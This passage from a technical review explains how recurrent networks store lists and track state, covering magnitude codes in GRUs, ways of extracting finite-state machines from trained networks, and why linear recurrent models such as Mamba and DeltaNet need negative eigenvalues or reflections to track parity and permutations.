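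Csordás and colleagues attribute the magnitude code to a shortage of dimensions. Giving every symbol at every position its own direction would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions in a 64-dimensional space, whereas the magnitude code needs only 30.

The 64-unit networks without feedback also had only 64 dimensions, yet they repeated 100% of the test lists, slightly more than the networks with feedback, so space cannot be the whole explanation. A linear decoder could read 89% of lists from their final states. Feedback probably matters because it makes peeling easy. When the network chooses an output, it turns a mixture into one exact symbol, which it gets back in a clean form and can subtract.

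Decoders trained on the final states of ordinary 64-unit networks support this:

| Decoder | Accuracy, trained with feedback | Accuracy, trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Small feedforward network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU that receives no feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU that receives its own outputs | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Decoder that peels off layers | 0.97 | 0.96 |

An onion representation is clearly much harder to read without feedback, but Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that a decoder without feedback cannot read it seems too strong. The GRU decoder without feedback still got a quarter of the lists right, and nothing prevents a large enough network from doing the peeling internally.

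### What a search for linear directions misses

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their state space. Its strong version applies to every concept a network uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the GRU result among the counterexamples to the strong version, along with circular codes for the days of the week in language models.

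The two-symbol example shows why a linear search fails. Any direction that responds to replacing b with a at position 2 responds ten times as strongly to the same replacement at position 1. Copying a subspace from one state to another therefore copies every layer in it. Linear decoders and rotations alone would have found almost nothing in the 64-unit networks, although those networks repeated 97% of lists.

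The state in the example is a weighted sum of symbol vectors, so only the reading is nonlinear. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a more general scheme in which an ordered pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By, with a different fixed matrix for each position, because a plain sum x + y would lose the order. If A and B are random orthogonal matrices, the two items end up in nearly perpendicular directions and are easy to separate. The magnitude code is the special case where A is the identity and B is 0.1 times the identity, so both items share the same directions.

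A linear search may also fail because it looks for the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues cite a language model trained on the board game Othello. Linear decoders identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours". The pair hypothesis was one attempt to rule out this mistake, but the small GRUs might still represent some other variable linearly. The success of the magnitude intervention makes that explanation less likely to be needed.

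### Was the intervention just fitted to the data?

If the map fitted for an intervention can be nonlinear, a high success rate alone is weak evidence that the network implements the proposed algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, some invertible map aligns any network with any algorithm. In their experiments, flexible nonlinear maps reached success rates above 80% on a small untrained network and close to 100% on untrained language models.

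The magnitude intervention is much less flexible than those maps. For 64 units it has 30 × 64 + 4 × 64 = 2,176 free parameters, while the rotation in the failed linear search has 2,016 and the assignment of coordinates adds several hundred more. The extra success therefore doesn't come from extra parameters. Csordás and colleagues also tested the interventions on lists outside the training set.

As a control, the same kind of intervention was fitted to their networks without feedback, where it succeeded only 24% of the time at 48 units and 41% at 64, so fitting it does not guarantee success. At 256 units and above, however, it succeeded at least 91% of the time with or without feedback, even in networks where each symbol has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that units with different decay rates can together imitate sharply closing gates. Success in a large network therefore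 does not show that the network relies on a magnitude code. The evidence for a magnitude code is stronger in the small networks because the gate values, the decoders and the failed linear searches all support it.

One remaining weakness is that the magnitude intervention inserts vectors from a fitted table, whereas a linear interchange intervention inserts values that the network itself produced on another input. A stricter test would leave out some combinations of symbol and position during fitting, such as one symbol at position 4, and then try the intervention on those. If a symbol has the same direction at every position, the intervention should still work. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible maps failed a similar test on a language task, in which the names in the test sentences did not appear in training.

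### Sensitivity to noise

Noise easily corrupts the later items in a magnitude code. If noise adds 0.02 to the second entry of (1.01, 0.1), the network still outputs a and b correctly, but this leaves a remainder of (0.01, 0.02), so the third output is b instead of a. With a separate unit of size 1 for each item, the same noise would not change the output.

Attractors could not easily correct errors in the state, because different lists can have very similar states. The lists a, b, a and a, b, b have states (1.01, 0.1) and (1, 0.11), which are only 0.014 apart, so dynamics that removed every error of size 0.02 would merge them. For nine items with a ratio of 0.4, the last layer is only 0.00066 times the size of the first.

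Numerical precision sets a similar limit. Just above 1, the 16-bit format bf16 can represent numbers only in steps of about 0.0078. With a fourth scale of 0.001, the list a, b, b, a gives (1.001, 0.11), but bf16 rounds the first entry to 1 and loses the last item. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that their networks learned the code easily in bf16. They suggest that many units hold redundant copies, which together provide more precision than a single copy. They did not report how much noise the trained networks tolerate.

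The code also forces a network to read the layers from the largest down, so the network can repeat a list in order (or in reverse, if the newest item is the largest) but cannot go straight to, say, the fifth item. The code is enough for the repeat task but would be a poor general-purpose memory.

### Related results since 2024

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication with GRUs on the repeat task. The follow-up with the most similar method is by Grant and colleagues, who trained GRUs and LSTMs to produce one response symbol for each demonstration symbol in the input. When the demonstration and response symbols differed, distributed alignment search found a subspace for a count that rises and then falls. The alignment was better in wider GRUs, much as larger networks were easier to align on the repeat task.

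When both phases used the same symbol, rotations worked poorly for GRUs. A general invertible linear map, which need not keep the subspaces at right angles, succeeded more than 95% of the time. But it worked equally well for a rival algorithm that keeps two separate counts, so the test could not show which algorithm the network used. Such a map probably would not have supported the linear hypothesis for the small list-storing GRUs, because a linear decoder doesn't require right angles either, and it read only 1% of their lists.

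Small networks without gates can also combine size and direction. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained networks, mostly with two hidden units, to reproduce each input after a fixed delay. In linear networks, every input shrank and rotated at each step, so its trace spiralled towards zero. The oldest inputs were therefore the smallest, the opposite of the order in the GRUs' magnitude code. Networks with ReLU instead packed inputs that were not yet due into directions that the readout ignores, and could erase an input abruptly once it was no longer needed.

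*Order by Scale* reports a related code in a small attention-only transformer, which accesses earlier inputs directly instead of carrying a recurrent state. The transformer encoded order in the relative sizes of vectors in a weighted sum. It was a deliberately constrained toy model, and the paper leaves looking for the same mechanism in large language models to future work.

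## Rewriting a network as a finite-state machine

The shift circuit and the magnitude code describe how a hidden state holds a list. A finite-state machine leaves out the hidden state and records only which past inputs have the same effect on all later outputs. It consists of a finite set of states, an output for each state and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol. The machine for running parity has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches between them and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. For GRUs that repeat lists of up to nine symbols, the machine would need a state for each of about 20 trillion lists, so this approach is best for small memories.

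### The procedure

1. Run the network on many input sequences, and record the hidden state and the output after every symbol.
2. Group the hidden states. Each group is a candidate state of the machine.
3. For every group and every symbol, record which groups the next hidden states belong to.
4. Split any group whose members give different outputs or go to different groups on the same symbol. Repeat this, because a split can create new conflicts in the groups that lead to it.
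5. Minimise the machine by merging states that no future input can tell apart. Hopcroft's algorithm, the usual choice, starts with one block of states per output and splits any block in which the same symbol leads to different blocks.
6. Compare the machine with the network on new and longer sequences.

For the one-unit latch with weight 2, pulses of ±1.95 and the sign of h as output, grouping the hidden states by sign is not enough, because the same negative pulse can affect two positive states differently. It takes the unit from its resting state of 0.9575 to −0.035, and the unit then settles in the lower memory. But if a positive pulse has just raised the unit to 0.9991, the negative pulse only takes it to 0.048, and it returns to the upper memory. Step 4 therefore splits the positive group at 0.975, the value at which the negative pulse exactly cancels the feedback. This split creates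 another conflict, because a positive pulse takes states above 0.117 to the new high group and smaller positive states to the lower positive group. With pulses of ±2.5, a negative pulse makes every positive state negative, and two groups are enough.

### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mirror the minimal machine for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states the result in terms of regions. If the computation is robust, the hidden states must form disjoint closed regions, one for each state of the machine, and each region must have a nonempty interior, so that it is more than isolated points or a thin sheet. The initial hidden state must lie in the region of the initial state. If symbol k leads from state j to state i, then

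F_k(X_j) ⊆ X_i

where F_k is the network's update for symbol k and X_j is the region for state j. Every hidden state in a region must also give the right output.

The latch with pulses of 2.5 satisfies these conditions with the intervals from 0.3 to 1.05 and from −1.05 to −0.3 as its regions. Every step, with or without a pulse, takes every point of either interval into the correct interval, even with noise of up to 0.05 at every step.

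The theorem has a corollary about noisy networks: if a network with finitely many units has noise in its hidden state and performs an algorithmic computation, that computation must be finite-state. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular* *Languages*, found that the original proof of the corollary was wrong and repaired it. (Regular languages are the sets of strings that finite-state machines can recognise.)

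The theorem justifies looking for regions in a network that computes robustly, but it does not establish that a particular trained network computes robustly. It also allows a region to consist of several distant pieces rather than one compact cluster. An extraction method may then find a separate state for each piece, and minimisation later merges these states.

### Grouping by position

In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues extracted finite-state machines by dividing the space of hidden states into regions. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tested two versions of this approach. One, which Omlin and Giles described in 1996, divides each unit's range into equal intervals. Each combination of intervals is a possible machine state, and a single hidden state that falls within it determines its output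 and transitions.

With two intervals per unit, a 50-unit network has 2⁵⁰ cells, about 10¹⁵. On Weiss and colleagues' networks, this method did not finish within 1,000 seconds. The partial machines it had built by then often had more than 60,000 states but covered almost no sequences of length 1,000. They were often over 99% accurate on the sequences they covered, though perhaps only because nearly every hidden state had its own cell.

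The other version uses k-means clustering, which places a chosen number k of centres among the recorded hidden states and assigns each state to the nearest centre. A majority vote then decides each cluster's output and transitions. This version needs far fewer groups, but the machine may disagree with the network even on the recorded sequences. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, tried it with k = 20 on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages over two letters used as the standard benchmark. It recovered the machines for six of the languages but was only 57% accurate on the last, b\*a\*b\*a\* (four runs of alternating letters, any of which may be empty).

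### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues' own method uses L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite-state machine through queries. A membership query returns the network's classification of one string. L\* assigns two strings to the same state until it finds a continuation that, when added to both, makes the network classify them differently. In the parity task, the empty string and 11 share a state, while 1 belongs to a different one.

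An equivalence query checks whether a machine proposed by L\* matches the network on every string. No practical exact test exists, so Weiss and colleagues build a second machine from groups of hidden states and search for a string on which the two machines disagree. They then run the network on that string. If the L\* machine is wrong, the string is a counterexample and L\* revises its machine. If the grouping is wrong, a classifier splits one group in two. All hidden states start in one group, and the first split is finer than later ones, cutting along up to ten hidden dimensions so that the search does not end too early.

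This method requires running the network on chosen strings, and it starts from one accepted and one rejected example. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, and every state in the final machine reflects a difference in the network's behaviour on actual strings. But agreement between the two machines does not prove that either matches the network. In one experiment, the search stopped at a two-state machine that described the network poorly.

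The method found the correct machine for all seven Tomita languages from GRUs with 100 units per layer, in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random languages and recovered the exact target machine from 36 of them.

The counterexamples can be more useful than the extracted machine. An LSTM that recognised simple email addresses was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The extraction failed, with L\* stalling at a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could describe what this network had learned.

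### Merging states

Merrill and Tsilivis start with a separate state for every prefix of every recorded string. This prefix tree reproduces the network's outputs on those strings but has no loops, so it cannot accept any string longer than the recorded ones. Their algorithm then merges two states if both accept or both reject and their hidden states have a cosine similarity above 1 − κ, where κ is a small threshold. Merging creates loops, and minimisation then removes redundant states.

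The method needs only a fixed set of strings, and the user does not have to choose the number of states. The condition on acceptance is meant to keep the machine consistent with the network on the recorded strings. For other strings, Merrill and Tsilivis prove a result about nearly saturated tanh networks, in which every unit is close to 1 or −1. After scaling each hidden state to length 1, let ε be the largest distance to its fully saturated version. Two sufficiently similar hidden states then belong to the same saturated state if

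√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε)

where d is the number of units. With 100 units and their usual κ of 0.01, ε must be below about 0.029.

On 100-unit tanh networks, 300 strings were enough to recover the first six Tomita machines every time. For the seventh, accuracy averaged 99.6%, and three of five runs recovered the exact machine.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it would be a bad criterion for a memory that stores information in the size of its state. In the one-unit latch, all positive states have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other, so the criterion cannot separate 0.9575 from 0.9991. In a network with a magnitude code, it could fail to distinguish lists that differ only in their later items.

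### From a machine to a program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned networks into short Python programs. They first searched for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on test data, then simplified its weights. If the recurrent update is linear apart from a constant, replacing the hidden state h with A h and the recurrent weights W with A W A⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged, provided the input and readout weights change to match. They chose A to make A W A⁻¹ as close to diagonal as possible.

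Simplification makes the mechanism visible in a network that adds up the last five numbers. The program extracted without simplification contains constants such as 198 and 483. The simplified program has five variables. Each takes the previous value of the one before it, and the output is their sum. This is an open-chain shift like the one Dobson and Ragni built into their networks.

Next, the method looks for integers or bits in the hidden states. In one dimension, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, with an offset of 0.2. For b bits, it looks for 2ᵇ clusters, tries every way of labelling them, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits allow 24 labellings, three allow 40,320 and four about 2 × 10¹³, so this step works only for very small memories.

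A network that added two binary numbers had four clusters. The program represents the clusters with an output bit and a carry bit, and updates both as in column addition. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, but the proof does not cover the network itself.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks that networks had learned perfectly. It solved running parity and addition modulo 3 but not addition modulo 4 to 8. Some failures came from noise or nonlinearity, which put a few wrong integers in the transition table. Others occurred because the networks stored continuous quantities, as in the task of finding the most frequent symbol so far.

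### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The methods so far assume a finite set of input symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends state merging to real-valued inputs by dividing them into classes, such as numbers from −10 up to 0 and from 0 to 10. If two sequences fall into the same classes at every step but the network produces different outputs for them, the division is too coarse and the user has to refine it. On a version of the Tomita languages with numbers instead of letters, the extracted machines agreed fully with the networks. These languages depend only on which of two intervals each number falls in, so a suitable division was easy to find.

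Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, extract machines that rewrite one string as another, for example "run" as "runs". They train plain recurrent networks to predict the output for each next symbol, penalizing updates that amplify differences. They then cluster the hidden states with k-means and split clusters with conflicting transitions, but drop conflicting transitions that are rare enough to be noise.

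On word inflection, the extracted machines nearly always beat classical algorithms that learn such machines directly from data. The extracted machines got 99% of test words right in Nyanja and 38% in Tagalog, where hand-written machines got 100% and 78%. The method did worse at predicting pronunciation and modernising old spelling. Ginn and colleagues attribute this to the output depending on later letters, which a network reading left to right has not yet seen. All these scores compare the machines' output with the correct words rather than with the networks' output, so they do not measure how closely the machines match the networks.

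| Method | What it needs | What holds without further testing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals | hidden states, number of intervals | no guarantee of agreement |
| k-means | hidden states, number of clusters | no guarantee of agreement |
| L\* queries | answers to any string, two examples | every counterexample is real |
| State merging | hidden states for a fixed set of strings, similarity threshold | agreement on those strings, by design |
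| Program extraction | a very small, accurate network with integer or bit states | nothing until the program passes its tests |

### How a parity machine forms during training

Extracting a finite-state machine at intervals during training can show how a network comes to behave like one. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) did this for running parity in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained a plain network with 100 ReLU units on all sequences of up to ten symbols, starting from small weights and using gradient descent without regularisation. The trained network also worked on the longer sequences they tested, up to length 10,000.

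The extraction method treats two hidden states as one if they are closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. At the start of training, the extracted machine had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training sequence, or 2,047 states for all sequences of up to ten symbols, including the empty one. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once all transitions led back to existing states, the machine was finite, and the error fell at all tested lengths at the same time. The average distance between hidden states grew throughout training, so a general shrinking of the space cannot explain the mergers.

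Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to how gradient descent corrects errors. Suppose two sequences require the same output and have nearby hidden states, but the network answers correctly for only one. Moving the other sequence's hidden state towards the correct one's improves its output, because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state.

Their model lets gradient descent move the two hidden states freely and gives each possible continuation its own adjustable output function, approximately linear between the two states. Let N be the number of continuations in the training data, and define:

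- D, the initial squared distance between the hidden states;
- S, the initial squared difference between their outputs divided by D, averaged over the continuations;
- T, the average squared difference between their target outputs;
- k, which is N times the learning rate of the hidden states divided by that of the output functions.

The squared distance at the end of training is then

A/2 + √(A²/4 + kT), where A = D − kS

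The states merge if T = 0 and A is negative. T is 0 when the two sequences require the same output after every continuation, and A is negative when their hidden states start close together relative to how steeply the outputs change between them. For example, let k = 1, D = 0.01 and S = 0.04, so A = −0.03. The states merge if T = 0, but move apart to a squared distance of 0.086 if T = 0.01. If T = 0 but D = 0.07, they approach each other and stop at a squared distance of 0.03.

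Small initial weights make the second condition easier to meet. If each step shrinks distances by an average factor G below 1, then D is roughly proportional to Gᵐ and S to Gⁿ, where m is the length of the shorter sequence and n the length of the shortest continuation. The condition A < 0 becomes

C < N Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. The theory therefore predicts that only long enough sequences merge, and only with enough data and small enough initial weights, but it doesn't give the threshold values.

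All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every future output, as the theory requires. The large number of pairs makes this check look stronger than it is, because almost any network that fits the training data would pass. Two merged states give almost the same output, and the network had no training error left, so they must have the same parity. In the parity task, two sequences with the same parity also have the same correct output after any continuation.

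The predictions about length and initial weights are less likely to hold by chance. Mergers began only above a certain sequence length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weights and the amount of data, all networks fitted the training set, but accuracy on sequences of length 100 jumped from 50% to 100% across a sharp boundary. They found similar results with tanh units and on tasks defined by random machines with up to seven states.

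The finished parity machine had far more than two states. Short sequences with the same parity often stayed separate, and so did some longer ones, perhaps because their hidden states never came close enough during training. If the count of merged pairs comes from a single network, only about a tenth of all pairs with equal parity merged. Hopcroft's algorithm reduced the machine to the expected two states. The redundant states cause no parity errors, because each one groups sequences of only one parity, so transitions between them always give the correct parity.

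The simple model predicts that agreeing pairs only move closer, so it cannot explain the tree phase on its own. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that hidden states for longer sequences move faster because the recurrent weights act on them more times. One state of a pair can then outpace the other before they merge. Consistent with this, pairs with very different lengths more often moved apart before merging in the trained network.

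Merrill and Tsilivis had seen a similar reduction on the Tomita languages. Their networks reached full accuracy within two epochs, but further training usually reduced the number of states in the unminimised machine and made the correct machine easier to extract. They suggested that growing weights push the tanh units towards saturation. Both effects may contribute, although saturation cannot explain the result with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit.

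### Where extraction goes wrong

If the threshold merges too many states, the extracted machine loses the network's memory. For strings that repeat "ab", Merrill and Tsilivis obtained a machine that accepted only the empty string at κ = 0.5. At κ = 0.01, the machine was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to two. It is therefore safer to start with groups that are too small, as long as there are enough strings for some states to merge. If no states merge, the result is just the prefix tree, and minimising it does not help with new strings.

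A machine can also be correct on short inputs and wrong on long ones. For example, under a lasting input of −0.55, the latch has only a slow point where its upper memory was. Ten steps after the input begins, the unit is at 0.720, and its last two steps were each shorter than 0.01. An extraction from ten-step sequences with a cutoff of 0.01 would merge these last states and draw an arrow from the merged state to itself. The machine would hold the bit forever, although the real unit eventually loses it. Testing on longer sequences or checking whether the merged states lie near a true fixed point exposes the error.

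Small differences between states can grow, as in the chaotic network of three tanh units that Kolen describes in *Fool's Gold*. He started it from 1,000 states within 0.01 of each other. By the seventh step they gave different outputs, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole attractor. Using smaller groups of states only delays this. By Casey's theorem, the objection does not apply to a robust finite-state computation, because nearby states may separate within a region but never end up in the wrong one.

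Kolen also argues that the choice of regions can determine what kind of machine an observer finds. He considers points moving round a circle at different speeds. Recording only whether a point is on the left or right gives a non-regular language that a context-free grammar can describe, while dividing the circle into three parts gives one that needs a more powerful grammar. This is less of a problem when a network's task fixes the inputs and outputs, because these determine the minimal machine. The choice of regions then affects whether the extraction finds that machine.

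Even a machine that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly does not show how the weights produce it. With strong enough pulses, the one-unit latch and the four-unit latch with a rank-one recurrent matrix have the same two-state machine, but the single unit holds its bit through its own feedback, while the four units depend on the connections between them. To connect the machine to the weights, one can find the fixed point or cycle for each memory state and use the Jacobian there to see how the network holds that state. For each transition, one also has to find which input and recurrent weights carry the hidden state from one region to the next. It is better to do this before minimisation, because minimisation may merge states that use different units and weights.

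## Discrete states in linear recurrent language models

A network that behaves like a finite-state machine must hold each state and move from it to the next. The networks so far do both with nonlinear units. Many newer recurrent language models instead update the hidden state linearly once the input is given:

h(t) = A(x) h(t−1) + B(x)

Here x is the current input, usually a token (a word or part of one). A(x) and B(x) can depend on x in any way but not on h. These models, known as linear recurrent networks or state-space models, include Mamba, whose A is diagonal, and DeltaNet, whose A is not. Their nonlinear parts sit between the layers and in the readout. (In many of them the state is a matrix, and each column follows this equation.)

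The models use this design for speed. Two such updates in a row make another update of the same form, so a computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, processing T tokens in about log₂ T rounds. A tanh inside the recurrence would prevent this.

### A memory without attractors

The Jacobian of a linear model is A(x) for every hidden state. If the model has two fixed points under a constant input, every state on the line through them is also a fixed point, so the model cannot have two separate attractors like those of the latch.

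A linear model can still do the flip-flop task. It sets A = 0 and B = ±1 on a pulse, and A = 1 and B = 0 otherwise. Each pulse erases old errors along with the old bit, but nothing removes errors between pulses.

It is harder to correct errors when the new state depends on the old one, as in parity. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove this in a few lines. Take an input sequence that should leave every stored value unchanged, such as two 1s in the parity task, and let its combined update be h → Ah + b. If c₁ and c₂ are the hidden states for two stored values, then Ac₁ + b = c₁ and Ac₂ + b = c₂. Subtracting gives

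A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂

So A does not change any direction that separates two stored values. An error in such a direction therefore persists, whereas the latch would shrink it.

### Parity needs a negative eigenvalue

One number is enough to track parity:

h(t) = (1 − 2x) h(t−1), with h(0) = 1

An input of 0 multiplies the state by 1, and an input of 1 multiplies it by −1. Starting from a state of 1, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states −1, −1, 1, −1. The final −1 means that the number of 1s in the input is odd.

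In the original Mamba, A must lie between 0 and 1. On a run of 1s, the state follows h(t) = a h(t−1) + b. If a is below 1, the state approaches a single value from one side. With a = 0.9, b = 1 and a start at 0, it approaches 10, and in bf16 it stops changing after about 33 steps, after which odd and even counts give the same state. If a = 1, the state can count the 1s, but a bf16 counter stops at 256, and the readout would have to distinguish odd from even numbers of any size.

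Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that this limit also holds for non-diagonal A and any finite number of layers. At finite precision, parity of unlimited length requires some A(x) with a negative or complex eigenvalue. The original DeltaNet has neither. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of both models to run from −1 to 1, which takes only a small change to the formula for A. They trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on up to 256. The scores are the best of three runs, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect:

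| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic, no brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

A one-layer model can't count modulo 3 if A(1) has only real eigenvalues, because a long run of 1s eventually leaves it at a single state or alternating between two. A rotation by 120°, which has complex eigenvalues, gives three states. In *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs*, Karuvally, Keller and colleagues (2025) built AUSSM, a diagonal model whose eigenvalues lie on the unit circle at angles set by the input. *Mamba-3* (2026) also introduced complex eigenvalues to improve state tracking.

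The rotation angle has to depend on the input. In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity and 95% on a modulo-3 task, where 0% again means guessing. With a fixed rotation, the scores fell to 4% and 1%, about the same as with no rotation. This is expected because a fixed rotation turns the state by the same angle whether the input is 0 or 1.

### Permutations need matrices that do not commute

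Suppose a ball lies under the first of three cups. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to the third position. The same swaps in the opposite order move it to the second. Diagonal matrices commute, so their product is the same in either order, and a diagonal A alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves that B does not make up for this. At finite precision, one diagonal layer can track a group (a set of reversible operations) only if the order of the operations doesn't matter. Two layers can track the permutations of three objects. The first layer records whether the number of swaps is odd, and the second moves around a cycle of three states in a direction that depends on the first. No number of diagonal layers can track all permutations of five objects.

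Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) had derived a similar limit from complexity theory in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. Constant-depth circuits can simulate Mamba, but they cannot compose permutations of five objects unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. In experiments on three groups of 60 elements each, a plain recurrent network needed one layer at every sequence length tested. Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew on the two groups where the order of multiplication matters. Constant-depth circuits can solve the task for one of these two groups, so the complexity argument does not explain why Mamba needed more layers on that group.

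DeltaNet's matrix is

A = I − β k kᵀ

where k, the key, is a vector of length 1 computed from the token. A multiplies the part of the state along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. So β = 0 changes nothing, β = 1 erases that part, and β = 2 reverses it, which is a reflection. With k = (1, −1, 0)/√2 and β = 2, A has rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which swaps the first two entries. With k = (0, 1, −1)/√2, it swaps the last two.

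The product of these two matrices cycles all three entries. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.866i, the same as those of the three-slot ring's shift matrix, although each factor has only real eigenvalues. The product of two reflections is a rotation by twice the angle between their keys. Any permutation that moves m objects is a product of at most m − 1 swaps, so four reflections are enough for any permutation of five objects.

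Grazzi and colleagues tested this on five objects. A one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully when the inputs contained only swaps, but every model failed before length 30 when the inputs included all permutations.

In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each token several reflections. They trained on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested on sequences of up to 512. As predicted, one layer needed two reflections per token for permutations of three objects and four for permutations of five. Two were enough for all permutations of four objects and for the 60 even permutations of five (those made of an even number of swaps), although the general construction calls for three and four, respectively. These two groups have the same structure as the rotations of a cube and of a dodecahedron, and two reflections can make any rotation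 in three dimensions.

### Reading reflections from a trained model

In a linear model, reading the Jacobian requires no search for fixed points. For one layer that sees only the current token, a table with one matrix per token describes every update:

1. Feed in each token and record β and k for every reflection. Do this separately for each head, one of several recurrences that run side by side in a layer.
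2. Multiply the factors to get A(x) and compute its eigenvalues.
3. Check the relations that the task requires. For a token that swaps two objects, for example, A(x)² should leave the stored state unchanged.

In deeper layers, x already contains information about earlier tokens, so the same token can produce different matrices.

Siems and colleagues recorded β for all 24 permutations of four objects in a model with two reflections per token. In one head, both values of β were close to 2 for every permutation. Three principal components accounted for over 95% of the variance of that head's keys, which is consistent with rotations in three dimensions.

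The values of β are the stronger evidence. The keys that swap entries of a four-entry vector, such as (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, also span only three dimensions, so the second test doesn't rule out ordinary permutation matrices. But an ordinary swap is a single reflection, and the product of two reflections is never a single reflection. A head that uses two full reflections for every permutation therefore can't be using ordinary permutation matrices, and rotations of a cube are the obvious alternative. Measuring the angles between the keys would be a stricter test. The cube's rotations, other than the identity, turn by 90°, 120° or 180°, so the lines along the two keys should be 45°, 60° or 90° apart.

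*Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) shows that eigenvalues alone are weaker evidence. One of its models splits the state into small blocks and freely mixes the entries within each block. When trained on permutations of five objects, this model learned negative eigenvalues with blocks of two or more entries and complex ones with blocks of three or more. It solved the task with blocks of five. A second model combines each entry only with its own past values. It could also have negative and complex eigenvalues, but it did worse as the number of objects grew, and using more past values did not help.

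### An exact solution hidden by the additive term

A model can also contain the right reflections and still fail. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, trained one-layer models on sequences of 32 tokens to follow the position of one object. The matrices A were products of exact reflections. Howe trained each model with and without B, and also tested the models trained with B after setting B to zero. All these models were essentially perfect at position 32. The table gives their median accuracy at position 512 over five runs.

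| Task | Reflections per token | With B | Trained without B | B removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Permutations of 4 | 3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Even permutations of 5 | 4 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Permutations of 5 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Modulo 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

On the first four tasks, removing B restored accuracy on long sequences in 18 of 20 runs without retraining. Removing B did not reduce accuracy at length 32 in any of the 49 runs that had fitted that length, contrary to Howe's prediction that B was responsible for the good accuracy there.

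B can cause errors that appear only on long sequences. Suppose a parity model computes h(t) = (1 − 2x) h(t−1) + 0.05. On random bits, the added errors partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of the sequence length. The sign of h is wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 sequences of length 32, but in about 18% of sequences of length 512.

Training seems to favour this error. Howe started some models at an exact solution with B = 0, but B grew during training. On permutations of five objects, accuracy at position 512 fell to 0.23. Howe suggests that B grows because reflections cannot lengthen the state, and a longer state makes the outputs more confident. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since larger readout weights would also make the outputs more confident.

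The modulo-3 task remains an exception, probably because two reflections can make a rotation by any angle. If the model learns 120.2° instead of 120°, the error is 6.4° after 32 increments but 102° after 512, past the 60° at which the nearest state changes. Howe does not explain why the permutation tasks don't drift similarly. The repair also worked less well when models had more reflections than they needed, succeeding on parity in only one or two of five runs.

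Howe's models needed three reflections for four objects, while DeltaProduct needed two. Howe attributes the difference to the task format. In the cube version, the four objects correspond to the cube's four diagonals, and a diagonal has no front or back, so a linear readout from a single vector cannot identify which diagonal an object is on.

### What a model can represent and what training finds

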